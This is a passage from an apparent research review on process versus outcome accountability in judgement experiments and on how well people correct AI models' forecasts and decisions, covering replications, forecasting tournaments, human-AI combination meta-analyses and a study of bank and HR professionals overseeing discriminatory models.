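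The fit of the cue abstraction formula showed a similar pattern. The formula fit the answers of students with low questionnaire scores better under process accountability than under outcome accountability, but its fit did not differ significantly between the two for students with high scores. The fit of the exemplar formula did not vary significantly with either accountability or thinking style. Students whose answers matched either formula more closely tended to be more accurate.

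This is the best evidence in the three studies that process accountability encourages people to use additive rules. If accountability had only made students less careless, both formulas should have fit better, because random answers worsen the fit of both. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how important the evaluation was to them, how much they wanted a good score and how well they understood the instructions. A general difference in effort is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

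But the evidence is less complete than the researchers' summary suggests. Averaged over all students, the cue abstraction formula did not fit significantly better under process accountability. When the researchers held its fit constant, the average advantage of process accountability fell only from 0.33 to about 0.28 points and remained significant. The difference between students with low and high questionnaire scores shrank more, by nearly half. Cue abstraction therefore accounts for a fair part of why some students benefited more than others, but for only about a sixth of the average benefit.

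Poor measurement may be part of the reason. The fit for each student was based on ten answers about five phones, and a noisy measure of strategy tends to understate how much strategy matters. The true share could be well above a sixth, but these data aren't enough to determine how far above.

### From equal errors to unchanged memory

De Langhe and his co-authors also argue that exemplar memory, or remembering past cases, can help in both kinds of task. If process accountability had improved exemplar memory, students should have done better in both. They did better only in the elemental task, so the improvement must have come from cue abstraction. The abstract of *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* presents as a finding that process accountability improves cue abstraction and leaves exemplar memory unchanged.

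The argument works only if students in the configural task remembered the phones well enough for an improvement to show up. One check is to compare their errors with those of someone who ignores the phones and always gives the same answer. The benchmarks in the next table are calculated from the scoring formulas and the amount of noise, not taken from De Langhe and his co-authors. The researchers set the noise so that scores correlated at about 0.90 with what the cues could predict.

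| Task | Always answering the mean, before noise | Always answering the mean, with noise | Knowing every phone's average score, with noise | Students' average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, elemental | 1.87 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.37 |
| Study 1, configural | 2.33 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.35 |
| Study 2, elemental | 2.96 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.61 |
| Study 2, configural | 3.43 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.41 |

In Study 1's configural task, noise raises the error of constant guessing from 2.33 to about 2.6, because nobody can predict the noise. Students' average error was 2.35. In Study 2, it was 3.41, almost exactly what constant guessing would give in that study without noise.

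The benchmarks with noise are probably the fairer comparison, since the researchers seem to have measured errors against the same noisy scores that students saw. By these benchmarks, students in Study 1 got about three fifths of the way from constant guessing to perfect knowledge in the elemental task and about a sixth of the way in the configural task. In Study 2, they got a little over a third of the way in the elemental task and a little under a fifth in the configural task. The configural figures are probably still too high, because the researchers kept all scores within the limits of the scale, which removes some of the noise and so lowers the error of constant guessing.

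The averages include the early trials, when nobody knew anything about the phones, so they may understate how much people had learned by the end. Errors did fall significantly between the first and last blocks of eight trials in both configural tasks, but they can fall without anyone learning which phones are popular. In Study 1, someone who picked whole numbers from 0 to 8 at random would have an error of about 3.5 before noise. If she noticed that most scores were in the upper half of the scale and answered 5 every time, her error would drop to about 2.4.

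The null result for accountability may therefore reflect how little either group learned. A task that few people learn can't show which kind of accountability helps learning, just as an exam that almost everyone fails can't show which of two teachers is better. The same problem affects the other evidence from the configural tasks. Motivation and puzzle scores were also unrelated to accuracy in these tasks, which De Langhe and his co-authors take as further support for their account. But if most students were close to guessing, hardly anything should predict their accuracy.

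The null result is evidence against a large effect of process accountability on exemplar memory. A student with a good enough memory could have learned all eight phones, so a large improvement in memory should have lifted at least some students well above guessing and produced a visible difference between the groups. A modest improvement is harder to exclude. The published figures for Study 1 imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the configural task that runs from an advantage of about 0.11 points for process accountability to one of about 0.19 points for outcome accountability. The data are therefore compatible with a process advantage half as large as the one in the elemental task.

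### What the missing conditions would have shown

The researchers did not fit their two formulas to anyone's answers in a configural task. They left this condition out of Study 3 because Studies 1 and 2 had found no difference in accuracy there for a difference in strategy to explain. But the equal accuracy could have several causes. Students in both groups may have remembered a few phones each, or they may all have given up and answered near the middle of the scale. Or those under process accountability may have tried harder to find additive rules without becoming more accurate.

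Trying harder in this way could have changed students' strategy without noticeably changing their errors. In Study 1's configural task, the best weight for every cue is zero. A student who wrongly gave C1 a weight of 1, but otherwise kept her answers centred on the mean, would have an error of 2.39 before noise, compared with 2.33 for constant guessing. The only direct measurement of exemplar memory comes from Study 3, where students had an additive rule to find and less need to remember individual phones. Showing that accountability also leaves exemplar memory unchanged in a configural task would require the same measurement there, and later experimenters set out to obtain it.

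None of the three studies had a group without accountability, so the difference of 0.27 points in Study 2's elemental task could mean that process accountability helped, that outcome accountability did harm, or both. If students with no accountability had also averaged 2.46, expecting an interview would have made no difference, and evaluating people on accuracy would have made them worse. If they had averaged 2.73, the whole gain would have come from expecting the interview. A manager should stop evaluating people on accuracy in the first case and start asking them about their methods in the second.

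Older experiments give some support to both readings. De Langhe notes that in Ashton's work people who had to justify their judgements were more accurate than a control group in an elemental task, and that Hagafors and Brehmer (1983) found that having to justify judgements made them follow an additive formula more closely. In the experiment by Arkes and colleagues, however, people who strayed from the additive rule when accountable for accuracy did worse than controls. Process accountability may well help while outcome accountability harms, but the phone studies don't show how much each contributed. The friendlier message that Patil and colleagues suspect in such experiments may also have contributed, because only the students under process accountability expected an interview.

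### From phones to business decisions

De Langhe and his co-authors think their results may help explain why so many companies evaluate staff, especially salespeople, on outcomes. They argue that business problems usually involve interactions between many factors, and that managers often solve them by recalling similar cases. For such problems, process accountability would have no advantage. This would remove one objection to outcome accountability, but it isn't a reason to prefer it, because students under outcome accountability did no better in the configural tasks than those under process accountability.

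The argument also depends on how closely business problems resemble the configural phones. In Study 1 an additive rule was no better than a constant guess. In Study 2 it was hardly better, with a lowest possible error before noise of 3.22, compared with 3.43 for the constant guess. Few business problems are likely to be this extreme. A high income may matter less to a loan officer when the applicant has large debts, but a higher income will rarely make default more likely. If process accountability works by encouraging additive rules, it should still help the loan officer, though perhaps less than in a purely elemental task. The three studies compared tasks near the two ends of the range, so they don't show how strong the interactions must be before the advantage disappears.

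The researchers suggest that the advantage may also shrink in harder elemental tasks, such as those with more cues, more noise or less time, because people may then turn to simple shortcuts instead of weighing everything. They never held the same students accountable for both process and outcome, so it is unknown whether adding an evaluation of accuracy would cancel the benefit of having to explain. It is also unknown whether the combination would help in configural tasks, where neither kind of accountability worked better than the other.

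## Do the findings hold up in replications, among professionals and in real forecasting?

Few independent researchers have repeated the experiments that compare process and outcome accountability, and those who did mostly found weaker effects than the originals. One replication followed the elemental phone task almost exactly.

### The phone task again

In his doctoral dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga repeated the elemental task with four-feature phones at the university where the original researchers had run it. He recruited students from the same pool and used the original accountability instructions word for word, and one of the original researchers reviewed his materials. Differences in procedure are therefore unlikely to explain any difference in results.

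Students under process accountability again made smaller errors than students under outcome accountability and described their own thinking as more analytical, but both differences were about half as large as in the original study. The uncertainty interval for each difference included both zero and the full original effect, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the advantage of process accountability.

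The accuracy result was also fragile. It met only the loosest of Sluga's three statistical thresholds. It still met that threshold after he removed nine students whose answers to check questions contradicted their instructions, but not after he also removed those whose answers were neutral. Removing people who hadn't taken in the instructions should make a real effect clearer, although the smaller sample also makes an effect harder to detect.

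The students' ratings of their own thinking suggest a reason for the smaller difference. Under process accountability, the average rating matched the original study's to one decimal place. Under outcome accountability, Sluga's students rated themselves as noticeably more analytical than the original students had, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of accountability. In a preliminary study with a different task, he found almost no gap on the same questionnaire.

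Other measurements fit the idea that process accountability makes people look for rules. After the task, students under process accountability knew more about which features mattered. They also took slightly longer over each prediction, but the difference was less than half a second and too uncertain to be strong evidence. Students who knew more, took longer or thought more analytically tended to make smaller errors, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.36.

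Sluga also added a version of the task in which two of the four features had no effect on popularity. He found no sign that these useless features changed the effect of accountability, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. Process accountability might have done worse with useless features, since having to explain a prediction had strengthened the dilution effect in the experiment about Robert's grades. A likely reason for the different result is that Sluga's students, unlike those who judged Robert, saw the true value after each prediction and could learn which features to ignore.

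In the last part of the task, students stated how confident they were that each prediction was close to the true score. Process accountability did not improve the calibration of these statements, although it had improved calibration in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's research. This may be because accountability improves only the judgements that people expect to defend. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's participants had to answer for their probabilities, while Sluga's had to answer only for their popularity predictions.

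### Justifying individual judgements

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, included a group that was accountable to nobody and measured how people reached their judgements in a configural task. Sluga and the original researchers had done neither. Hoffmann and colleagues expected that having to justify judgements would push people towards cue abstraction, so that they would do worse in a configural task and better in an elemental one.

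Their participants learned to estimate the toxicity of invented bugs. Each bug had four features, such as the length of its legs and the number of spots on its back, and each feature had a value from 0 to 5. In the first experiment, 144 people had a configural task:

toxicity = (4×C1 + 3×C2 + 2×C3 + C4 + 2×C1×C2×C3 + C2×C3×C4) ÷ 8.5

In the second, 110 people had an elemental task:

toxicity = 4×C1 + 3×C2 + 2×C3 + C4

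For example, one bug has the values 5, 5, 4 and 0, and another has 5, 5, 0 and 1. In the elemental task their toxicities are fairly close, at 43 and 36. In the configural task they are 29 and 4, because the second bug's C3 value is 0, which makes both products 0.

People judged 25 bugs ten times each and learned the true value after every judgement. On 20 of these 250 trials, chosen at random, the justification group had to explain in writing how they had reached their judgement. They knew that another person would try to reproduce the judgement from the explanation, and a closer match gave them a better chance of winning a 50-euro voucher. The request came without warning and only after the judgement, so they had a reason to think carefully on every trial. The control group explained nothing. The configural experiment also had a group that only stated how much toxin each feature contributed,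 to separate the effect of justifying a judgement from the effect of putting it into words. Finally, everyone judged 15 new bugs without feedback or explanations.

| | Configural: justification | Configural: stating contributions | Configural: control | Elemental: justification | Elemental: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49 | 47 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| Error at the end of training | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
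| Error on new bugs | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Best described by cue abstraction | 49% | 36% | 44% | 78% | 87% |
| Best described by exemplar memory | 49% | 64% | 56% | 18% | 11% |

Justification had neither of the expected effects. Hoffmann and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the configural task, the Bayes factor for the error on new bugs was 0.18, so the data were about 5.6 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. In the elemental task, the Bayes factor for the hypothesis that justification reduces this error was 0.09, or about 11 to 1 against it. In the elemental training phase, a test for an effect in either direction was inconclusive (0.56), although a test for an improvement gave 0.21.

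The configural result is more informative than the one from the phone studies, where most students learned little. Always answering with the average toxicity of the 25 training bugs would have given an error of about 8.3 (calculated from the published list of bugs), and every group was well below that by the end of training. Errors on new bugs also depended on strategy, averaging 4.8 to 5.3 for people best described by exemplar memory and 6.2 to 7.1 for those best described by cue abstraction. If justification had moved many people from exemplar memory to cue abstraction, their errors should have risen.

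In the configural task, the Bayes factor for a difference in strategy between the groups was 0.002, or 500 to 1 against a difference. The raw shares are less conclusive. Cue abstraction, the rule-based strategy, best described 49 per cent of the justification group and 44 per cent of the control group. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 percentage points fewer rule users in the justification group to about 25 points more. A shift like the one Hoffmann and colleagues expected could still exist, but the data give no particular reason to think it does.

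The effect on accuracy in the configural task is also uncertain. The published averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.7 points for people who had to justify their judgements. In the elemental task, the range is from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.1. Any benefit is therefore likely to be small, while the harm could be larger.

### What people wrote, and how sure they were

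Justification did make people less confident. After each judgement and any explanation, participants estimated how far their judgement was from the true value. In the configural task, these estimates were about 0.2 standard deviations higher on trials with a justification than on the trials just before and after. The increase was similar in the elemental task. People who only stated each feature's contribution showed no such change, so the doubt seems to have come from having to justify the judgement.

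The loss of confidence was probably warranted. On new bugs in the configural task, the justification group estimated its average error at 3.3 points, but its actual error was 6.2. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the measure of actual error gives extra weight to large misses, but a gap of this size suggests overconfidence. However, the loss of confidence didn't last beyond the trial or lead to better judgements.

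The explanations were mostly superficial. Hoffmann and colleagues had raters code a sample of them. In the configural task, people mentioned between two and three of the four features on average, but discussed how important the features were in only 9 per cent of explanations. In the elemental task, where people could have written down a simple formula, only 8 per cent of explanations described a calculation. The quality of people's explanations was almost unrelated to their accuracy in the configural task and only weakly related to it in the elemental task.

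The explanations were also a poor guide to how people had judged. Across both experiments, people best described by exemplar memory mentioned earlier bugs in 8 per cent of the explanations that gave a reason, and people best described by cue abstraction did so in 6 per cent. An evaluator could hardly have told the two groups apart from these explanations. This is a problem for process accountability in general, because the evaluator usually knows only the process that people report.

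### Is outcome accountability doing the harm?

The phone studies found that people did better under process accountability than under outcome accountability in elemental tasks, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that they did no better under process accountability than with no accountability. Both results could hold if process accountability does little and outcome accountability makes people worse, as Hoffmann and colleagues suggest. They point out that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) and DeCaro and colleagues (2011) also found that process accountability did not make people more accurate than no accountability in tasks that people can solve with a rule. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and the ability to tell cases apart in another, but not overall accuracy.

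The experiment by DeCaro and colleagues is also the best evidence that attention to process can do harm. Participants learned to sort objects into categories. In one kind of task, a rule they could put into words was enough, while in the other they had to combine several features in a way that is hard to express. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, filming participants made them worse only at the second kind, probably because they more often gave up their intuitive approach and tried explicit rules. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that this happens more readily in sorting, where people can form simple if-then rules, than in estimating a number by cue abstraction.

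The design of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment poses a problem for their explanation that outcome accountability was to blame. They paid everyone for accuracy on every trial and offered a bonus for reaching a target at the end of training, so even the control group was somewhat accountable for outcomes. Their explanation still stands if that pressure was weak. If it was strong, their control group resembles the outcome groups in the phone studies, and the lack of a difference is direct evidence against the original finding. The experiment would then also partly answer a question the phone studies left open, because the justification group would have been accountable for both process and outcome and did no better than people accountable for outcome alone.

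The idea that outcome accountability does harm by causing stress also has little support. According to Sluga, nobody tested it for twenty years, until Häusser and colleagues did and found no evidence that outcome accountability was more stressful than process accountability.

Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that 20 written explanations in 250 trials may have been too few to change participants' habits, and that an interview might have put more social pressure on them than writing for an unknown reader. That could explain why their participants changed less than the students in the phone studies, who expected to defend themselves face to face.

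### Failing projects and losses, tried again

The finding that process accountability helps people abandon failing projects has a worse replication record. *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021), the failed replication mentioned earlier, began as an attempt to extend Simonson and Staw's experiment by testing what happens when people are accountable for both process and outcome. The researchers kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as possible but did not reproduce its effects, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger accountability manipulation. The failure matters because the original had interviews for both groups, which made it less open than most studies to the objection about friendlier treatment.

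Some of the same researchers had a similar experience with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Vieider reported in 2009 that accountability reduces it. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023) tested which of two kinds of accountability was responsible, but found no effect of either in two experiments. They then turned to a direct replication of Vieider's study.

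### Regulators and project funding

Most of this evidence comes from students. According to a review cited by Schillemans (2022), 83 per cent of experiments on accountability took place in a laboratory and 73 per cent used student samples. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, Schillemans's own study, therefore tested professional regulators as well as students. It involved six organisations and 248 participants. He gave them a case with conflicting and incomplete information, and varied whether they expected to have to explain their judgement.

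In Schillemans's experiment, regulators who expected to explain themselves took longer, remembered the facts of the case more accurately and did not give too much weight to the information they had read last. This is good evidence that accountability makes professionals work more carefully. Schillemans also set out to measure how accurate the judgements were and how well people connected different pieces of evidence, but his summary does not list either as an improvement. He also does not compare accountability for process with accountability for outcomes, so the experiment can't show which is better for professionals.

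Professional regulators were significantly more accurate than students, which makes results from students harder to apply to them. People who already know how to read a case may gain less from being asked to explain themselves. Regulators also often work with standards so loosely worded that nobody can establish the right answer, even afterwards, which makes it difficult to hold them accountable for outcomes.

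An experiment by Dalla Via, Perego and van Rinsum comes closer to an ordinary business decision, although its 83 participants were again students. Van Rinsum (2020) describes the task in *How to improve project funding decisions*. Each participant played a manager in a clothing company that had tried longer opening hours for a year. They used the results of the trial to decide how much to invest in the project, from nothing to 100,000 euros. The best amount was 52,000 euros, and above that the company would start to lose money.

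The researchers told half of the students that their evaluation would depend only on how close they came to the best amount. The others had to write a justification, and their evaluation would depend on its reasoning. Some students in each half also received a cause-and-effect diagram linking measures such as on-time deliveries to customer satisfaction and then to operating income.

Among students under outcome accountability, about 5 per cent found the best amount without the diagram and about 30 per cent found it with the diagram. Under process accountability, 33 per cent found it on average, and the diagram made no further difference. Eye tracking showed that students under process accountability searched the data more thoroughly, and that the diagram helped people find the relevant figures quickly.

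The gap between 5 and 33 per cent is far larger than any difference in the phone studies, but it probably exaggerates the advantage. If the four groups were of equal size, 5 per cent is one student out of about 21. The share of students who found the exact answer also does not measure how far off the others were. If most of the others chose something near 50,000 euros, the practical difference would be small.

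Even so, the experiment complicates the division between elemental and configural tasks. Van Rinsum notes that the decision's true effects on performance were not linear, yet process accountability still helped. The students had all the data and made a single decision, so they could work out the answer instead of learning it from many examples. When careful reading is enough to solve a problem, having to explain oneself may still help even if the cues are related in a complicated way. And if a diagram brings people under outcome accountability to nearly the same level, a company could improve its decisions by presenting data better, without changing how it evaluates anyone.

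### Ten months of geopolitical forecasting

Real forecasters work for months on questions that no fixed formula can answer. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament about world politics. It randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability, a hybrid of both, or no accountability.

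Forecasters who were accountable in any of these ways were more accurate than those who were not. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew during the tournament. The elemental phone task produced the opposite ranking. The tournament also had a control group, which the outcome group beat, and this counts against the idea that outcome accountability generally makes people perform worse.

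The growing gap suggests that forecasters needed time to benefit. If outcome accountability makes it easier to abandon an established method, ten months give forecasters many chances to notice that theirs isn't working. Feedback alone can't explain the difference from the laboratory, since students in the phone studies learned the true score after every prediction. But the students worked for a single session on a formula that never changed, while in political forecasting a method that suits one question may fail on the next.

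In the tournament, forecasters under process accountability shared what they knew more effectively, which made people who read their contributions more accurate. The hybrid condition produced better accuracy than process accountability alone and better sharing than outcome accountability alone. An organisation that pools the work of many analysts might therefore want them to explain their forecasts, even if doing so does little for their own accuracy.

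These forecasts are hard to place on the scale from elemental to configural. Some political questions may depend on factors that simply add up, such as the size of a party's lead in the polls and the time left before an election, while others depend on how several governments react to each other. The tournament shows that the laboratory ranking can reverse in real forecasting, but not that interactions between cues are the reason.

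### How large the advantage is, and for whom

In the original elemental tasks, process accountability reduced the average error by 10 to 19 per cent compared with outcome accountability. If Sluga's estimate is right and errors vary about as much from person to person as in those tasks, the true reduction is about 5 to 10 per cent. The benefit compared with no accountability may be smaller still. In Hoffmann and colleagues' elemental task, the largest gain within the confidence interval was about 5 per cent.

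An effect of this size would be useful, but it may not justify the time it takes to write and read explanations. It is also small enough that an experiment with 20 or 40 people per group could miss it or, by chance, overestimate it several times over.

In the phone studies, the benefit went mainly to students who were weaker at finding rules or less fond of analytical thinking, but nobody has independently tested this pattern yet. It is the most useful part of the finding to confirm, because managers would then know whom to ask for explanations. Until then, the case for process accountability is strongest for inexperienced people who have all the relevant evidence in front of them. For people who forecast a changing world over many months and get regular feedback on their accuracy, the best available evidence favours holding them accountable for that accuracy, preferably while also asking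 for their reasons.

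## How well do people correct a model's forecasts and decisions?

The people who judged phones, bugs and investment projects worked without a model. In other experiments, participants see a model's answer and decide what to do with it, but the researchers don't vary what participants are held accountable for. These participants are usually more accurate than people working alone. But when the model is more accurate than people, they are usually less accurate than the model alone.

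### Measuring reliance

Reliance is easiest to measure when participants record their own answer, then see the model's, and then give a final answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used this design and set out the usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the model's. It overstates reliance, because people also match the model when they had already reached the same answer themselves. The switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the model's, avoids this problem but doesn't show whether they were right to switch. For that, researchers look at the cases in which the first answer and the model's differ, and calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

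RAIR = switches to a correct model answer ÷ cases in which only the model was right

RSR = correct first answers kept ÷ cases in which only the person was right

A low RAIR is a sign of under-reliance, and a low RSR is a sign of over-reliance.

Suppose a loan officer must approve or reject each of 100 applications. The model's answers are correct for 80 of them, and her own first answers are correct for 70.

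| First answers | Applications | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 12 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 |

Her RAIR is 60 per cent and her RSR is 70 per cent, so in both kinds of disagreement she makes the right choice more often than not. She corrects seven of the model's mistakes but replaces eight of its correct answers with wrong ones, so the bank gets 79 correct decisions instead of the 80 it would have got from the model alone. She could easily miss this, because her own accuracy is nine points higher with the model's help. Neither measure covers the ten applications that she and the model both got wrong, where no disagreement prompts her to look again.

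The officer beats the model only if the mistakes she corrects outnumber the ones she adds:

(cases only she got right × RSR) > (cases only the model got right × (1 − RAIR))

With an RSR of 70 per cent, she needs a RAIR above 65 per cent. Suppose the bank then buys a better model, which is right about 90 applications. Only the model is right in 25 cases, and only she is right in 5. With the same RSR, she now needs a RAIR above 86 per cent, so she has to be more selective about overriding a better model.

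### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers used to disagree about whether people distrust algorithms in general. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed the alternative, and named this algorithm aversion. They suggested that people forgive such mistakes more readily in other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite and called it algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, 88 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's.

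Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, point to several differences that may explain the conflict. Participants in the first experiments who hadn't seen how the algorithm performed were indifferent to it or preferred it. The algorithm that 88 per cent of people preferred was almost perfect. The experiments also differed in whether the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate or another person's. People give any advice less weight than their own judgement, so someone who chooses her own estimate over an algorithm's may be overconfident rather than averse to algorithms. That explanation doesn't apply when the alternative is another person's estimate.

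Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could make small corrections to its forecasts. Several more recent papers that Sele and Chugunova cite found no aversion even among people who had to hand over the decision completely. A general aversion to algorithms therefore looks unlikely. We can infer little about how well people will correct an algorithm from their willingness to use it.

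### Adjusting predictions of maths scores

Sele and Chugunova used one experiment to test both whether people would use a model's estimates and how well they corrected them. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background, favourite subject and career plans. Before each block of five predictions, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from an earlier participant. They knew that both sources' estimates were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles for any student.

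The estimate automatically became the prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it first. Everyone could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy on one randomly chosen prediction. Nobody learned the true ranks during the task.

People chose the model 66 per cent of the time when they couldn't change its estimates and 73 per cent of the time when they could. Those who could make changes were also more confident in their predictions (48 against 41 on a scale from 0 to 100). But their predictions were slightly less accurate, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the unchanged estimates (p = 0.04).

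Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, although they could have submitted the number already on the screen, so the problem wasn't a lack of engagement. They moved the estimates by 6.9 percentiles on average, counting those they left unchanged. If every change had gone towards the true rank without passing it, the average error would have fallen to about 10.5. Instead it rose by 0.6, so the helpful and harmful changes roughly cancelled out.

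People can make a model's estimates less accurate even if their changes aren't systematically wrong. If an estimate is 20 percentiles too high and someone moves it by 10 in a random direction, the error becomes either 10 or 30, which still averages 20. If the estimate was exactly right, the same change creates an error of 10. Changes made without knowing the direction of the error therefore make accurate estimates worse without improving inaccurate ones on average.

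Participants also corrected large errors less well than small ones. Sele and Chugunova counted an error as large if the estimate was at least 26 percentiles off, as about a quarter were. People changed 60 per cent of these estimates, compared with 64 per cent of the others, and the changes they made were smaller (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). This held for estimates from both sources. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an emergency brake.

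That conclusion is limited because participants had the same nine facts as the model. A large error in this task usually means that a student did surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, which a reviewer couldn't have predicted from those facts. The experiment shows that people can't correct errors they have no way to detect and that they make changes anyway, but not whether they would miss an error that a careful reader could find in the file.

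Automation bias made only a small difference. Participants changed the model's estimates as often as the human ones, but when they made a change, it was about 0.9 percentiles smaller for the model's estimates. On average, their final predictions were no more accurate with the model's estimates than with the human ones. When Sele and Chugunova asked whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions, the average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

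### How combinations compare with the better party alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined how typical such losses are. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured the performance of people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

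| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where people were the better party | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was the better party | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

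The first two rows answer different questions. If the law requires a person to make the decision, a bank will want to know whether a model helps that person, and it usually does. If the bank is free to use the person, the model or both, it should compare the two together with whichever is better alone, and on average the two together do worse.

In decision tasks people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Loan approvals are decision tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the result for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

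The result depended most on whether people or the AI system did better alone. One of the pooled experiments illustrates this well because it used the same screens and an equally accurate AI system for several tasks. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI system alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When they classified pictures of birds, the AI system alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

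Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possible reason is that people favour their own answers, which does more harm when the model is usually right in disagreements than when the person is. But this habit can't explain why people and the model together did better on the bird task than either did alone. People must have switched to the model's answer mainly when it was right, which supports the suggestion that they knew when to trust themselves.

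The results vary widely around these averages, and most of that variation remains unexplained. The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, since the better of two measured averages tends to be an overestimate. This bias is unlikely to explain the large losses where the AI was clearly stronger. In more than 95 per cent of the cases, people made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, so the results are mostly about review and provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Adding explanations or confidence levels to the output made no significant difference.

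Most of those AI systems predate today's generative models. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find, read and analyse experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95 per cent interval −0.52 to −0.18). Almost none of the papers were in the earlier analysis, so this is close to an independent replication. The confidence intervals overlap too much to conclude that the losses have grown.

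The newer analysis is less reliable in one respect, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Unlike the older one, it found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task. Both patterns come from comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways, so they are leads for further research.

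### Professionals who lend and hire

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight, which the EU's AI Act prescribes as a safeguard, prevents discrimination. It recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany, whereas Sele and Chugunova's participants were mostly students. According to the Centre's own account, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one programmed to be fair.

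Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public, who served as the applicants, add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they borrowed money and decided how much to return. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Recruiters' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, and bankers' pay on how much one of theirs had returned.

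About a third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used the applicants' gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told those who had a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. With the fair model, the gender difference disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without one. A fair model can therefore reduce discrimination, but its reviewers may reintroduce some of it.

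Yet the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They also earned no more with a model than without one, although the researchers calculate that most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The calculated gain may be too high, however, because the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals later judged. The models were random forests, which can fit the cases they were trained on much better than new ones.

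The participants' pay also gave them a reason to disregard the warning about discrimination. These professionals earned money by choosing good performers, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones in the researchers' tests (about 91 to 92 per cent against 85 per cent). A reviewer rewarded only for performance has little reason to correct a model for discriminating. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, interviewees put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

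### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

A bank that compares only its reviewers' accuracy could miss a change in the kind of mistakes they make. Suppose two loan officers each judge 100 applicants, 50 of whom will default. The first officer approves 20 of the future defaulters and rejects 5 of the good borrowers. The second approves 5 of the defaulters and rejects 20 of the good borrowers. Both officers judge 75 applicants correctly.

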